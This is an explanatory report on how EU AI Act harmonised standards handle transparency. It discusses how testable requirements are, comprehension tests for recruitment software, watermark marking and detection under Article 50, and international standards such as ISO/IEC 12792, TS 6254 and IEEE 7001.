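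Defenders of the system argue that public authorities check the standards. For the AI Act, the Commission has decided to have its own staff assess them. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fit together. The national votes, the enquiry, and the right of member states and the European Parliament to object are further checks.

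These checks are better at finding gaps than at judging thresholds. An official who compares a draft with Article 13 will notice if it omits the accuracy figures, but if the draft lets recruiters misread one score in five, the Act gives the official no number to compare that with. The Commission also says it may not interfere with technical content once a standard meets the law's requirements and the procedure was correct. One of its review criteria is that drafters should avoid interpreting legal requirements, though it is difficult to see how a standard could set a pass mark for "sufficiently transparent" without doing so.

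When standards are missing, the Commission can write its own rules, called common specifications, but that would not automatically make the drafting more open. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, recommends clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in that process. However, the Commission is at least subject to EU law on access to documents and answers to the European Parliament.

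The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the proposal aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, partly by setting clearer deadlines and letting other standards organisations contribute. It also contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), an analysis for the open-technology group OpenForum Europe. SBS and two other business groups welcome the proposal's aims but ask for stronger representation of small firms (*Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026). The Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, so it is unlikely to affect the first AI Act standards much.

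### What an outsider can check

Access depends on the type of document and how far the standard has got.

| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Working drafts before the enquiry | Participants and some Commission officials |
| Agendas, minutes and lists of participants | Participants and some Commission officials |
| Draft at the enquiry stage | Anyone, through a national standards body |
| Published standard, not yet cited | Anyone who buys it |
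| Cited standard | Anyone who buys it or requests it from the Commission |

The Commission has much better access to draft standards than the public. CEN (2026) notes in its report on 2025 that the Commission can consult CEN's drafts at any time. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on the projects, but has to refer readers who want details to their national standards body because the work is confidential.

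Closed drafts give companies on the committee a head start. Their experts can see months in advance which measurements a standard is likely to require, so the companies can start designing products accordingly. A university group that wants to build an independent test has to wait for the enquiry, and the text may change again afterwards.

After citation, the group can get the standard but may still struggle to apply it. For example, a clause might require a provider to test whether an "appropriate" sample of users understands the output. Without the minutes, the group would have only the word "appropriate" to help it decide whether a sample of 12 is a breach. The minutes might show that the experts considered a minimum of 50 people and rejected it, which would help. The provider's test reports would also help, but they are part of the technical documentation, which the Act reserves for authorities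 and notified bodies.

Normative references can create a further obstacle. The Commission's reasoning ties free access to citation in the Official Journal, but a cited standard may take its test method from an ISO standard that the Journal does not cite. An outsider could then read the requirement for free but have to pay for the test method.

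## What makes a transparency requirement testable?

The rules for drafting standards are more explicit about verifiability than the Commission's request. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the rulebook for writing international standards, allows only requirements that can be verified, and it excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. CEN-CENELEC follow the same rulebook with European modifications. A committee that follows these rules cannot copy "sufficiently transparent" from Article 13 into a clause without putting it in verifiable terms.

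A testable requirement needs four things in its text:

- an object, meaning the exact thing under examination, such as version 3.1 of a program or the instructions that come with it;
- a property of that object, such as how quickly it stops;
- a method for finding out whether the object has the property;
- a pass criterion, which separates results that conform from results that do not.

Independent assessors who apply the method to the same object must also reach the same verdict, which drafters cannot guarantee just by writing it into the standard. Article 14, on human oversight, calls for a stop button. The requirement "The stop function of version 3.1 shall halt all processing within two seconds in each of 20 trials" contains all four parts, and two laboratories with stopwatches would rarely disagree on the result. "The stop function shall be easy to use" has an object and a property but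 no method or pass criterion.

Before publishing a clause, a committee can give two assessors the same files and measure how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can mislead because some agreement happens by chance. If each assessor passed 90 of 100 files, chosen at random, they would still agree on about 82. Agreement on 86 at the same pass rate would therefore be weak evidence that the clause had guided them.

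ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide to writing documents that assessors can use, distinguishes between requirements for the object being assessed, test methods, and rules for assessors. The distinction is useful because a standard can easily have one without the others. For example, it might list everything that instructions must contain but give no method for checking whether anyone understands them.

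### What a pass proves

"The provider shall test its instructions on users before release" is a process requirement. The assessor reads the company's procedure and looks for records that people followed it. A pass shows that the company did the testing. But unless the clause also specifies what to do about a bad result, the company could find that half its users misread the output, file the result and release the product anyway. EN 18286, the quality management standard, consists largely of process requirements.

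"The instructions shall state the system's error rate" is a document requirement. The assessor checks it by looking for the figure in the instructions. This takes little effort and produces few disputes, but a pass proves only that the figure is there. Assessors would have to test the system to find out whether the figure is correct, and watch users read it to find out whether it helps them.

A performance requirement sets a result that the assessor measures, such as the share of users who interpret an output correctly. It comes closest to the purpose of Article 13 but is also the most expensive to check. A pass covers only the version, users and conditions tested, so an update to the screen layout could invalidate the result.

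*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, favours requirements on products over requirements on organisations. It expects standards on human oversight to produce "verifiable outcomes" through tests that involve people where necessary. It is looser on transparency, where it expects information to be comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable for its audience. An assessor can use a list to check whether information is comprehensive, but needs to test it with readers to check whether it is understandable.

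### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a program that gives each job applicant a score from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants for a vacancy. Article 13 requires a design that lets recruiters interpret the scores. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

A document check might require the instructions to state:

- what the score predicts;
- how often applicants in each score band went on to pass an interview;
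- whether recruiters can compare scores between vacancies;
- for which groups of applicants the score is less accurate.

Two assessors would almost always agree on whether a manual contains the four statements. But they would both have to pass a 90-page manual that puts the third statement in a footnote on page 71, because they are checking only whether the statements are present, not whether users are likely to find them.

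A comprehension test would reveal the problem with that manual. The assessor gives 50 recruiters who have never used the program its instructions and 15 minutes to read them. The assessor then shows them an applicant who scored 82 for one vacancy and another who scored 74 for a different vacancy, and asks which is stronger. The correct answer is that the scores can't be compared, because the program scores applicants only against others for the same job. The standard requires 90% of recruiters to answer correctly, and 46 of the 50 do.

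That is 92%, so the program seems to pass. But another 50 recruiters might have done worse. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share for all recruiters. For 46 out of 50, the interval runs from about 81% to 98%. The estimate meets the 90% threshold but the lower bound doesn't, so the clause has to specify which of the two must reach 90%.

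Either choice causes problems with a sample this small. If the estimate has to reach 90%, 45 correct answers out of 50 are enough, and a program that only 85% of recruiters understand would pass about one time in five. Its maker could also repeat the test until it passed, with about a 70% chance of succeeding within five attempts, so the clause would have to require companies to report every attempt. If the lower bound has to reach 90%, only a perfect score would pass, and a program that 95% of recruiters understand would fail more than nine times in ten. A larger sample helps, but with 92% correct answers it takes roughly 900 recruiters to bring the lower bound up to 90%, which few small software companies could pay for.

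The clause would also have to settle other details. A multiple-choice question with three options lets a third of confused recruiters guess correctly. Experienced recruiters may do better than new ones, and a provider that knows the question in advance can put the answer in large type on the first page. If the clause leaves these matters open, two honest assessors can get different results from the same program. Recruiters may also understand an explanation that misdescribes how the program works, so checking the explanation's accuracy takes a different kind of test.

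The 90% threshold would still allow one recruiter in ten to misread scores, perhaps for every vacancy that recruiter handles, and applicants would suffer the consequences. The provider could set the figure, since Article 9 requires it to test against thresholds defined beforehand. But a provider that expects 75% of recruiters to read scores correctly has an obvious reason to set the threshold at 70%. The choice is political as well as technical, so it would be reasonable for JTC 21's specialists to decide how to measure comprehension and for a public authority, such as the Commission, to make the final decision on how much is enough.

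### Web accessibility mixes measurement and judgement

European standards already require digital products to be understandable and usable. The World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) set criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The European standard EN 301 549 adopts many of these criteria and is a harmonised standard under the EU's law on public-sector websites.

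Some of the criteria are purely numerical. At WCAG's middle level, AA, ordinary text needs a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. The ratio is

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

where L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white gives 21 to 1. Software can calculate the ratio from the colour codes, and every assessor gets the same answer.

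The consortium chose a threshold of 4.5 to 1 to compensate for the contrast sensitivity that people with roughly 20/40 vision typically lose, so anyone who finds it too strict or too lax can challenge the vision research behind it. Like any numerical threshold, it is still arbitrary at the edge. On a white background, the grey #767676 passes at 4.54 to 1, while #777777, which is one step lighter and practically indistinguishable, fails at 4.48 to 1.

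Other criteria need a human assessor. For example, an image that conveys information must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose, so that a blind user's screen reader can read it aloud. Software can detect that the text exists, but an assessor must decide whether it is adequate. "Chart" is not an adequate description of a graph of unemployment since 1990, but assessors will differ on some harder cases.

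EN 301 549 has an annex that lists, for each requirement, the conditions in which it applies, the procedure for checking it, and what counts as a pass. For web pages, the procedure is usually to check that the page does not fail the corresponding WCAG criterion, so the assessor still has to make the judgement that criterion requires. Still, the annex makes clear what the assessor has to look at and when.

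A transparency standard could use the same mixture. Checking the list of statements in the recruitment program's instructions is like checking that a text alternative exists, and testing whether recruiters understand those statements is like judging whether the text is any good. But the comprehension test has no equivalent of the vision research to support a threshold, so a committee that wrote 90% into a standard today would struggle to justify choosing it over 85%.

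### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50's duty to mark AI-generated content looks much easier to test, because software can count the successes and failures. An assessor needs both the detection rate, which is the share of marked items that the detector recognises, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other items that it wrongly flags. Neither is much use alone, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Researchers therefore often fix the false-alarm rate and report the detection rate at that setting. *Rel-Zero* (2026), a paper on recognising images after AI editing, uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million human-made photographs it checked.

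#### What the guidelines and the code require

The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on Article 50 that a provider has to mark its content and also make a means of detection available, so a watermark that nobody outside the company can read does not comply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and under the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they were to apply only after formal adoption in all languages.

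The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, requires providers that sign it to put at least two marks on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. One is digitally signed metadata attached to the file, and the other is an imperceptible watermark embedded in the content. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text of fewer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no watermark.

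The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that do not sign have to convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

Article 50 requires marking and detection to have four qualities. The table shows how the guidelines define each quality and what the code requires signatories to do to meet it.

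| Quality | Meaning in the guidelines | Main duties in the code | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Distinguishes the provider's AI content from other content in normal conditions | Measure error rates on varied samples of marked and other content | "Low error rates", with no figure |
| Robustness | Still does so after common alterations and attacks | Repeat the measurements after operations such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing and printing and scanning, and assess resistance to attacks | "Intended performance levels", with no figure |
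| Effectiveness | Detects the provider's marks and enables people to distinguish its AI content | Assess whether people can access and understand the detection results | No quantitative metric |
| Interoperability | Works across systems and providers | Provide at least one of several forms of shared access to detection | Access in place by 2 February 2027 |

The code comes closer to being testable than Article 13 does, because for reliability it specifies an object, a property and the outline of a method. Its definition of "error rate" is carelessly worded, though. Read literally, it covers only content that the detector misclassifies as AI-generated and leaves out marks that the detector misses. The measure on reliability makes sense only if providers report both kinds of error.

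The pass criterion, "low error rates", is the weak part, and the ISO/IEC drafting rules exclude phrases of this kind. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, providers test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice, so a company largely chooses its own test images, edits and target error rate. Authorities can review the results and demand access to the marking and detection tools, but they would have no common figure to apply, so the authority in one country could accept an error rate that another rejects. A provider could be fined because an authority interprets "low" more strictly than it did. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

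In *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026), the law firm Paul Weiss concludes that either the technology is not yet good enough, or the Commission has no clear view of what that technology is and how to standardise it. Both could be true, and the code states that in most cases no single marking technique meets all four requirements.

A detector that is always right can still be ineffective if people misread how it presents its results. The code allows providers to test this with panel studies but does not require them to, and it sets no pass mark. It also encourages providers to follow EN 301 549 and WCAG when designing the page that displays the result, so part of that page would have to meet numerical criteria.

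#### Whether marks survive editing

Recent experiments suggest that the choice of edits can decide whether a watermark passes a robustness test. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three watermarking methods designed to be robust, and the watermarks from all three remained detectable after JPEG compression or blurring. The researchers then changed the images with AI editors that follow written instructions. After edits with one of them, FLUX.1 Kontext, the detector found only 16 to 24% of the watermarks in bedroom pictures and 34 to 42% in church pictures. For everyday scenes, where the instructions included lighting changes and small additions, it found 61 to 75%. A different editor, DiffusionCLIP, left 95 to 100% of the watermarks detectable.

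A provider that tested only compression and blurring could honestly report excellent robustness. An authority that edited marked images of bedrooms with FLUX.1 Kontext would find that most of the marks had gone. The code does not clearly require this second test of robustness. Its examples of typical processing include filtering, cropping and changes of file format. It lists regeneration under attacks, even though someone who asks an AI editor to brighten a photograph is not attacking the mark, and it lets the provider choose which threats are plausible.

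The damage may be smaller than these figures imply, because the company behind the editor often has to mark the edited image itself. But Article 50 exempts standard editing, and the guidelines count lightening and darkening an image as a minor alteration. Such an edit could destroy the old watermark, and the company would have no duty to add a new one. Signatories of the code also promise to make best efforts to preserve existing marks on images people feed into their systems, but this promise covers only marks in the metadata.

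A shared test would deal with much of the disagreement. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) proposes embedding a watermark in a fixed set of images, running an editor on them with a fixed set of instructions, and measuring how much of the watermark and the image quality remains. It treats ordinary editing separately from deliberate removal, which is sensible because the two call for different pass marks. In October 2026, *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) added a benchmark for images, and *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) added one that also covers audio and video. Under the code, the AI Office can endorse a benchmark after consulting the AI Board and a taskforce of signatories. That would give assessors a common method, though they would still need a pass mark.

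Durable marks are harder to achieve in text. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, point out that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who adapts their attempts to remove it, and that ordinary edits weaken the statistical signal. No provider could therefore meet a clause requiring text marks to survive every attack. *Watermarking* proposes a certificate before release, signed reports from the detector, and recalibration once the system is in use, without claiming that the mark survives everything. This seems the right approach, because an assessor can check a limited claim such as "detectable after the following edits". The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts for now, so the public may be unable to check the text they read.

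A mark can also survive without leading a platform to label the content. In its first audit, the news site Indicator published 516 posts to test whether social media platforms would label AI-generated content, and five major platforms repeatedly failed to do so. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports some progress in its second audit, in March 2026, including more consistent use of metadata by Google. But *AI disclosure on social media*, an article from IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, reports that Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The images carried a mark, and those three platforms apparently did not look for it. Both audits predate the duty to mark content, and the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve marks and enable people to identify them. A provider could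 therefore pass every test in the code while social media users see no sign that an image came from AI.

### Should a general standard contain a number?

The main AI Act standards are horizontal, meaning they apply to many kinds of system in many sectors. The same transparency clause may have to work for software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses creditworthiness. Drafters face a dilemma over whether to include a numerical threshold in such a clause.

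The best argument for a numerical threshold is that the company under assessment no longer decides what is sufficient. Assessors in different countries also reach the same answer, and buyers can compare products. Small firms would know when they had done enough, without needing the lawyers a large company can afford to argue about the word "appropriate". A number is also easier to criticise. If a standard lets one recruiter in ten misread a score, ANEC or a trade union can object to that figure at the enquiry, but would have trouble objecting to "appropriate comprehension".

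The Joint Research Centre, however, doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The same reasoning applies to comprehension tests. A 90% pass rate might be tolerable for a program that sorts applications for a recruiter to read in full, but far too low for one whose output leads directly to rejections. A committee that must set one figure for both will probably choose one that most companies can already meet.

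A low numerical threshold could do more harm than none, because a provider that met it would gain the presumption of conformity once the Commission cited the standard. Companies would also have a reason to prepare for the test, for example by explaining only the points that the questions cover. A detection rate that is ambitious in 2026 may be easy to achieve in 2028, before the next edition of the standard is published.

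The Joint Research Centre's solution is to have the provider choose the metrics and thresholds and show that they are "demonstrably appropriate and effective" for the Act's aims. This adapts well to different products, but the assessor then checks whether the provider's reasons for choosing 80% are good enough, rather than whether 90% of recruiters understood the score. This document check relies heavily on judgement, so two assessors could easily disagree.

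Marking and interpretation probably need different approaches. The detection task is much the same for image generators from different companies, so a general standard could reasonably set a minimum detection rate for a fixed false-alarm rate and list of edits. Article 50 would still allow for technical feasibility, but under the guidelines feasibility is objective and does not depend on one company's resources. A provider therefore could not use its budget to excuse a poor watermark if better ones were on the market.

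For interpretation, a general standard could specify nearly everything about the comprehension test except the pass mark. It could set out who takes the test, how many people are needed, who writes the questions and how to calculate the confidence interval, and require the provider to give deployers the result. An employer choosing between two recruitment programs could then see, for example, that 92% of recruiters understood one and 71% understood the other. Standards for particular sectors could add pass marks later, when there are enough results to show what good products achieve and which misunderstandings harm applicants. Until then, a provider with a poor result could still conform to the standard, so authorities would have to rely on Article 13 itself to act against that provider.

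## What do the international standards on transparency and explainability specify?

JTC 21 can borrow from many international standards. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, reports that SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had published 44 standards and was developing another 48 by July 2026. Two of the published standards deal directly with transparency. ISO/IEC 12792 lists the information that people might need about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes ways of explaining a system's behaviour. Both mainly give drafters a vocabulary. IEEE 7001, from the engineering association IEEE, is closer to a test because it grades systems in levels.

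### Standards, specifications and reports

The letters in an ISO/IEC document's number show its type. An International Standard, such as ISO/IEC 12792, has no extra letters. It needs the votes of two-thirds of the national bodies taking part in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or on which the experts cannot yet agree a full standard. The committee reviews it within three years, compared with five for an International Standard. A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, such as a survey of current practice, and may not set requirements. ISO/IEC TR 20226, on the environmental sustainability of AI, is an example.

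A document's verbs are a better guide to how demanding it is than its rank. An International Standard can consist entirely of definitions or advice, while a lower-ranking Technical Specification may contain strict requirements. ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities, and an assessor cannot fail a company for not doing something that the document only says it "can" do.

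### ISO/IEC 12792 lists what a company could disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out a taxonomy, or systematic classification, of pieces of information about an AI system, called elements. It explains what each element means and who might need it. The taxonomy has four levels. The table uses invented examples for a program that ranks job applicants.

| Level | Some of the elements | Example for a recruitment program |
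|---|---|---|
| Context | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures | How the program changes the work of recruiters |
| System | Intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, logging, access to internal elements, comparison with alternative systems | A warning not to compare scores between vacancies |
| Model | Type of technology, features extracted from the input, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), computing costs, functional correctness | Which facts the model takes from a CV |
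| Dataset | Provenance, biases and limitations, preparation, maintenance | Where the CVs used for training came from |

Different people need different parts of this information. A customer can use the system level to decide whether the program suits its vacancies, and an auditor can use the documentation to help check whether the system meets its requirements. The context level includes information for workers and consumers. Much of the system level overlaps with the instructions for use under Article 13, and much of the model and dataset levels overlaps with the technical file under Annex IV.

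The levels also let companies reuse each other's documentation. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model might document it at the model level and add recommended and precluded uses. A company that builds the model into its own product can then refer to that documentation and write new system-level documentation for the product. It can drop the original list of uses if that list is irrelevant to the product.

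The model level comes closest to describing how the system works internally. ISO/IEC describes it as documenting "the internal functioning of the system", but its headings cover matters such as the algorithm, the features and the procedure for building the model. A provider could complete them all accurately for a large neural network without anyone knowing why the network gave a particular applicant a score of 82.

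#### What it means to conform to a taxonomy

The elements are optional. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the identical European edition, calls them useful to consider in at least some cases but adds that they "do not necessarily apply to all use cases and systems". It explains that a system that analyses images may have no language variety to report, and that the maker of a new type of system may have nothing to compare it with. Other reasons involve weighing transparency against other interests. For example, publishing proprietary source code is inappropriate, and revealing how much data labellers earned could invade their privacy.

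Under ISO/IEC 12792, an organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each element to decide how much transparency is appropriate for its case. This is sensible for a document that covers every kind of AI system, but it leaves an assessor with little to check. One recruitment software company might document 60 elements, while a competitor documents six and concludes that the rest would cost too much. The wording seems to allow both to say that they used the standard. An assessor could check that they used its terms correctly, for instance that the entry under "precluded uses" lists uses the provider rules out.

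The taxonomy becomes more useful when another standard refers to it. A clause such as "The provider shall document the intended purposes, functional limitations and precluded uses described in ISO/IEC 12792" would give every assessor the same three items to look for. One of the stated aims of ISO/IEC 12792 is to serve as a basis for more specific transparency standards.

### TS 6254 describes ways of explaining a system

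ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), the specification on explainability, tries to clarify inconsistent terminology. It defines explainability as the property that enables a given human audience "to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Some researchers call this property interpretability and use "explainability" for something else. TS 6254 uses "explainability" for both concepts and does not define interpretability separately.

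TS 6254 defines a model as *intrinsically* interpretable if its structure or content holds its decision process in a form that people can understand. Access to the model's internals is not enough, and according to a note to the definition, a structure with millions of parameters would not usually qualify. TS 6254 therefore splits the term "black box" into two. A closed box is one where outsiders can see only the outputs, while an opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. A large language model with published weights is therefore opaque but not closed.

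The two ISO/IEC documents also define transparency slightly differently. Both draw on ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's general vocabulary for AI, under which a provider makes appropriate information "available" to stakeholders, but TS 6254 changes this to "communicated". The change could affect a test, because a provider can make information available by putting a PDF on its website, but an assessor checking for communication might ask whether the deployer received it.

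#### An explanation need not give the real reason

TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale from a justification. A rationale for a decision identifies causes that affected the system's decision process. A justification identifies grounds sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system relied on them. An explanation expresses either one in a way people can understand.

A bank's model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's postcode when the applicant also has debts above the bank's limit, which would have been enough for a refusal. "Your debts are too high" is then a justification, and under TS 6254 it counts as an explanation even though the model relied on the postcode. If the applicant paid off the debts, the model could refuse the loan again because of the postcode, which the explanation left out.

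ISO/IEC accepts this trade-off for some audiences. Developers need to know about a system's inner workings to fix it. A loan applicant may benefit more from an explanation that focuses on factors they can understand and change, even if it puts comprehension and control ahead of "faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". This can be reasonable when a decision has several true causes and the applicant can influence only one of them. But if a European standard required only "an explanation as defined in ISO/IEC TS 6254", a provider could satisfy it with a justification. Drafters who want providers to give the real causes would have to require a rationale.

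Two other definitions describe properties that an assessor could measure. *Behavioural accuracy* is how closely the decisions predicted from an explanation match the ones the system makes. *Simulatability* is how well people can work out the output by applying the stated criteria in their heads. If a provider explains that its program rejects applicants with less than three years' experience, an assessor can apply that rule to 100 new applicants and count how many results match the program's decisions. If 93 match, the rule predicts the program's decisions well, but this doesn't show that the program uses experience, because a program that rejected people for being young might produce almost the same list. The definition of behavioural accuracy doesn't set a pass mark.

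#### Methods and properties

TS 6254 sorts the technical approaches into four classes:

- Empirical analysis studies how a system behaves on chosen data. It includes error analysis and ablation, in which researchers remove part of a system and see what changes.
- Post hoc interpretation analyses a model after training. A local explanation concerns one decision, such as one applicant's score, while a global explanation concerns how the model generally works.
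- Inherently interpretable components are parts that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build the system so that it produces explanatory material, for example by dividing a task into steps or generating a written rationale along with the answer.

The specification also names properties that help people describe the explanation they need, including the audience's expertise, the scope, completeness and depth of the information, and the path of reasoning. The explanation can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, based on examples or interactive. An employer buying recruitment software could use these terms to ask for "a local, textual explanation for recruiters without statistical training", which is clearer than "explainable AI".

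TS 6254 offers guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. Its introduction describes a list of approaches that stakeholders "can use" to comply with regulation. A provider can choose from the list, but it cannot fail TS 6254 in any clear sense. An annex covers limitations, which in an ISO/IEC draft of the specification included confirmation bias, over-interpretation, excessive persuasion and information overload. The experts therefore knew that an explanation can mislead its audience.

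Definitions this broad can lead to very mild checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) links the Act's requirements to things an assessor can verify. One of its interpretability checks is that technical terms are explained, with ISO/IEC 22989 as the reference. The check is reasonable for a manual, but a program could pass it without anyone understanding how it arrives at its scores.

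### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 25059

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, concerns the organisation behind an AI system. It was the first international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures through which a company runs its work. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes the standard's method as "Plan-Do-Check-Act". A company sets objectives and decides how to handle risks, puts those plans into practice, checks the results and corrects what went wrong.

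Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, or safeguards, on matters such as company policies, internal organisation, data, the AI system life cycle and information for interested parties. The company decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving out the others. One control calls on it to determine what information users of a system need and to provide it. An assessor can examine how the company made this decision, but a company that concluded after a proper review that recruiters needed only two pages of instructions might well conform.

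ISO/IEC 25059 extends a general model of software product quality to AI systems. It makes transparency one of the quality characteristics, along with others such as robustness and the user's ability to control the system. These characteristics are matters of degree, so a buyer could in principle rank two recruitment programs by how transparent they are. The evaluator would still have to choose what to measure and what result is good enough. The current edition dates from 2023, and Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development again in July 2026.

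### IEEE 7001 grades transparency in levels

IEEE 7001-2021 covers autonomous systems, including robots and software such as chatbots and loan recommendation systems. IEEE (2021) describes the standard's content as "measurable, testable levels of transparency". IEEE offers the PDF free of charge through its GET programme.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft that preceded it. The draft separates five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group there is a scale from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5. In a shortened version for robots, the levels for accident investigators are:

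1. A recording device captures the situation around the robot before and during an accident.
2. The robot also keeps a log, with dates and times, of its sensor inputs, the user's commands and the outputs that move its parts.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions.
4. The log also records the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers give investigators tools to visualise the log.

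Under the draft's test, a required property "is demonstrably present or it is not". To check for level 2, for example, an assessor could drive a delivery robot towards a wall, press stop, and then open the log. The log should contain the sensor readings, the stop command and the signals to the wheels, each with a date and time. If the commands are missing, the robot does not reach level 2, however good the rest of the log is. It stays at level 1 if it has the recording device.

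This gives an assessor an object, a property and a pass criterion, but only part of a method. The draft describes the recorder in very general terms, so two assessors could disagree about whether a robot that logs its sensors once a minute passes, even though such a log would be useless for investigating a collision. A shared logging standard would help, but Winfield and colleagues noted that none existed in 2021 for robots in general. ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems, may eventually fill part of that gap.

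Level 4 is harder to assess. If engineers wrote the robot's rules by hand, the log can name the rule that made it stop. A neural network has no such rule to log, so the engineers would have to add a method that generates a reason, and that reason might be wrong. An assessor who only checked that the log had an entry under "reason" would miss the error. Unlike the ISO/IEC definitions, the draft's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. To apply that requirement fully, an assessor would have to compare the logged reasons with the causes of the robot's behaviour, but the levels include no procedure for doing this. The same problem affects level 3 for users, which requires the robot to have a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?"

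The working group set some levels higher than most products could reach at the time, to encourage designers to improve their products. Level 5 for users had no definition in the shortened version. JTC 21 has less freedom to set requirements that most products cannot yet meet, because the Commission's request ties it to techniques the field already accepts.

#### A grade is not a pass mark

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with only a suitable user manual could qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore warn that stating only "system x is compliant with P7001" would be misleading. They say a proper claim gives the level for every group.

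They show this with an invented robot teddy bear, RoboTED. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because parents get a manual and an interactive online guide. It reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot. For certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, it reaches level 2. A parent or regulator can see from this profile that the toy records what it did but not why.

The draft leaves the designer to decide which levels are enough, based on an assessment of the ethical risks. In another example, a company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for accident investigators and explains that higher levels are unnecessary because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. Giving a reason is better than giving none, because critics can challenge it, but the company still chooses its own target.

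Winfield and colleagues expected later standards for particular fields, such as healthcare or autonomous vehicles, to make the general definitions more precise. Those standards could also set minimum levels. For example, a rule requiring recruitment software to reach level 3 for users would be short and easy to check, but it would ensure only that the software offers an explanation.

IEEE's work on explainable AI is more tentative. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* classes IEEE 7001 as a standard that assessors can check conformity with, but treats IEEE 2894, a 2024 framework for explainable AI, as advisory. ISO and IEC likewise address explainability in a guidance document.

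### European adoption has no legal effect under the Act

The five documents have reached different points on the way into the European system.

| Document | Type | European status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | International Standard | European standard since November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Technical Specification | National publication in some countries, without the EN prefix |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | International Standard | Put to enquiry for adoption |
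| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | International Standard | European standard since 2024 |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | IEEE standard | No European edition |

SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 12792 with JTC 21 under the Vienna Agreement, and CEN approved it on 29 August 2025. The national members of CEN and CENELEC then had until May 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. They have no such obligation for TS 6254. The Danish edition, Danish Standards' *DS/ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), is labelled "DS-information", and the British edition, BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), is a "PD", or published document, and neither number contains "EN" or "CEN".

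Like the planned European edition of ISO/IEC 42001, EN ISO/IEC 12792 gives companies that follow it no presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC adopted the international text "without any modification", and its table of contents shows no Annex ZA. The Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal either.

Adding an Annex ZA would not solve the problem, because there would be little to put in it. Article 13 requires the provider to state the system's intended purpose and its expected accuracy. The taxonomy has entries for both subjects, but it lets an organisation decide which elements are worth disclosing. A provider could follow the taxonomy and still omit something the Act requires, so the Commission would have no good basis for presuming that the provider had complied.

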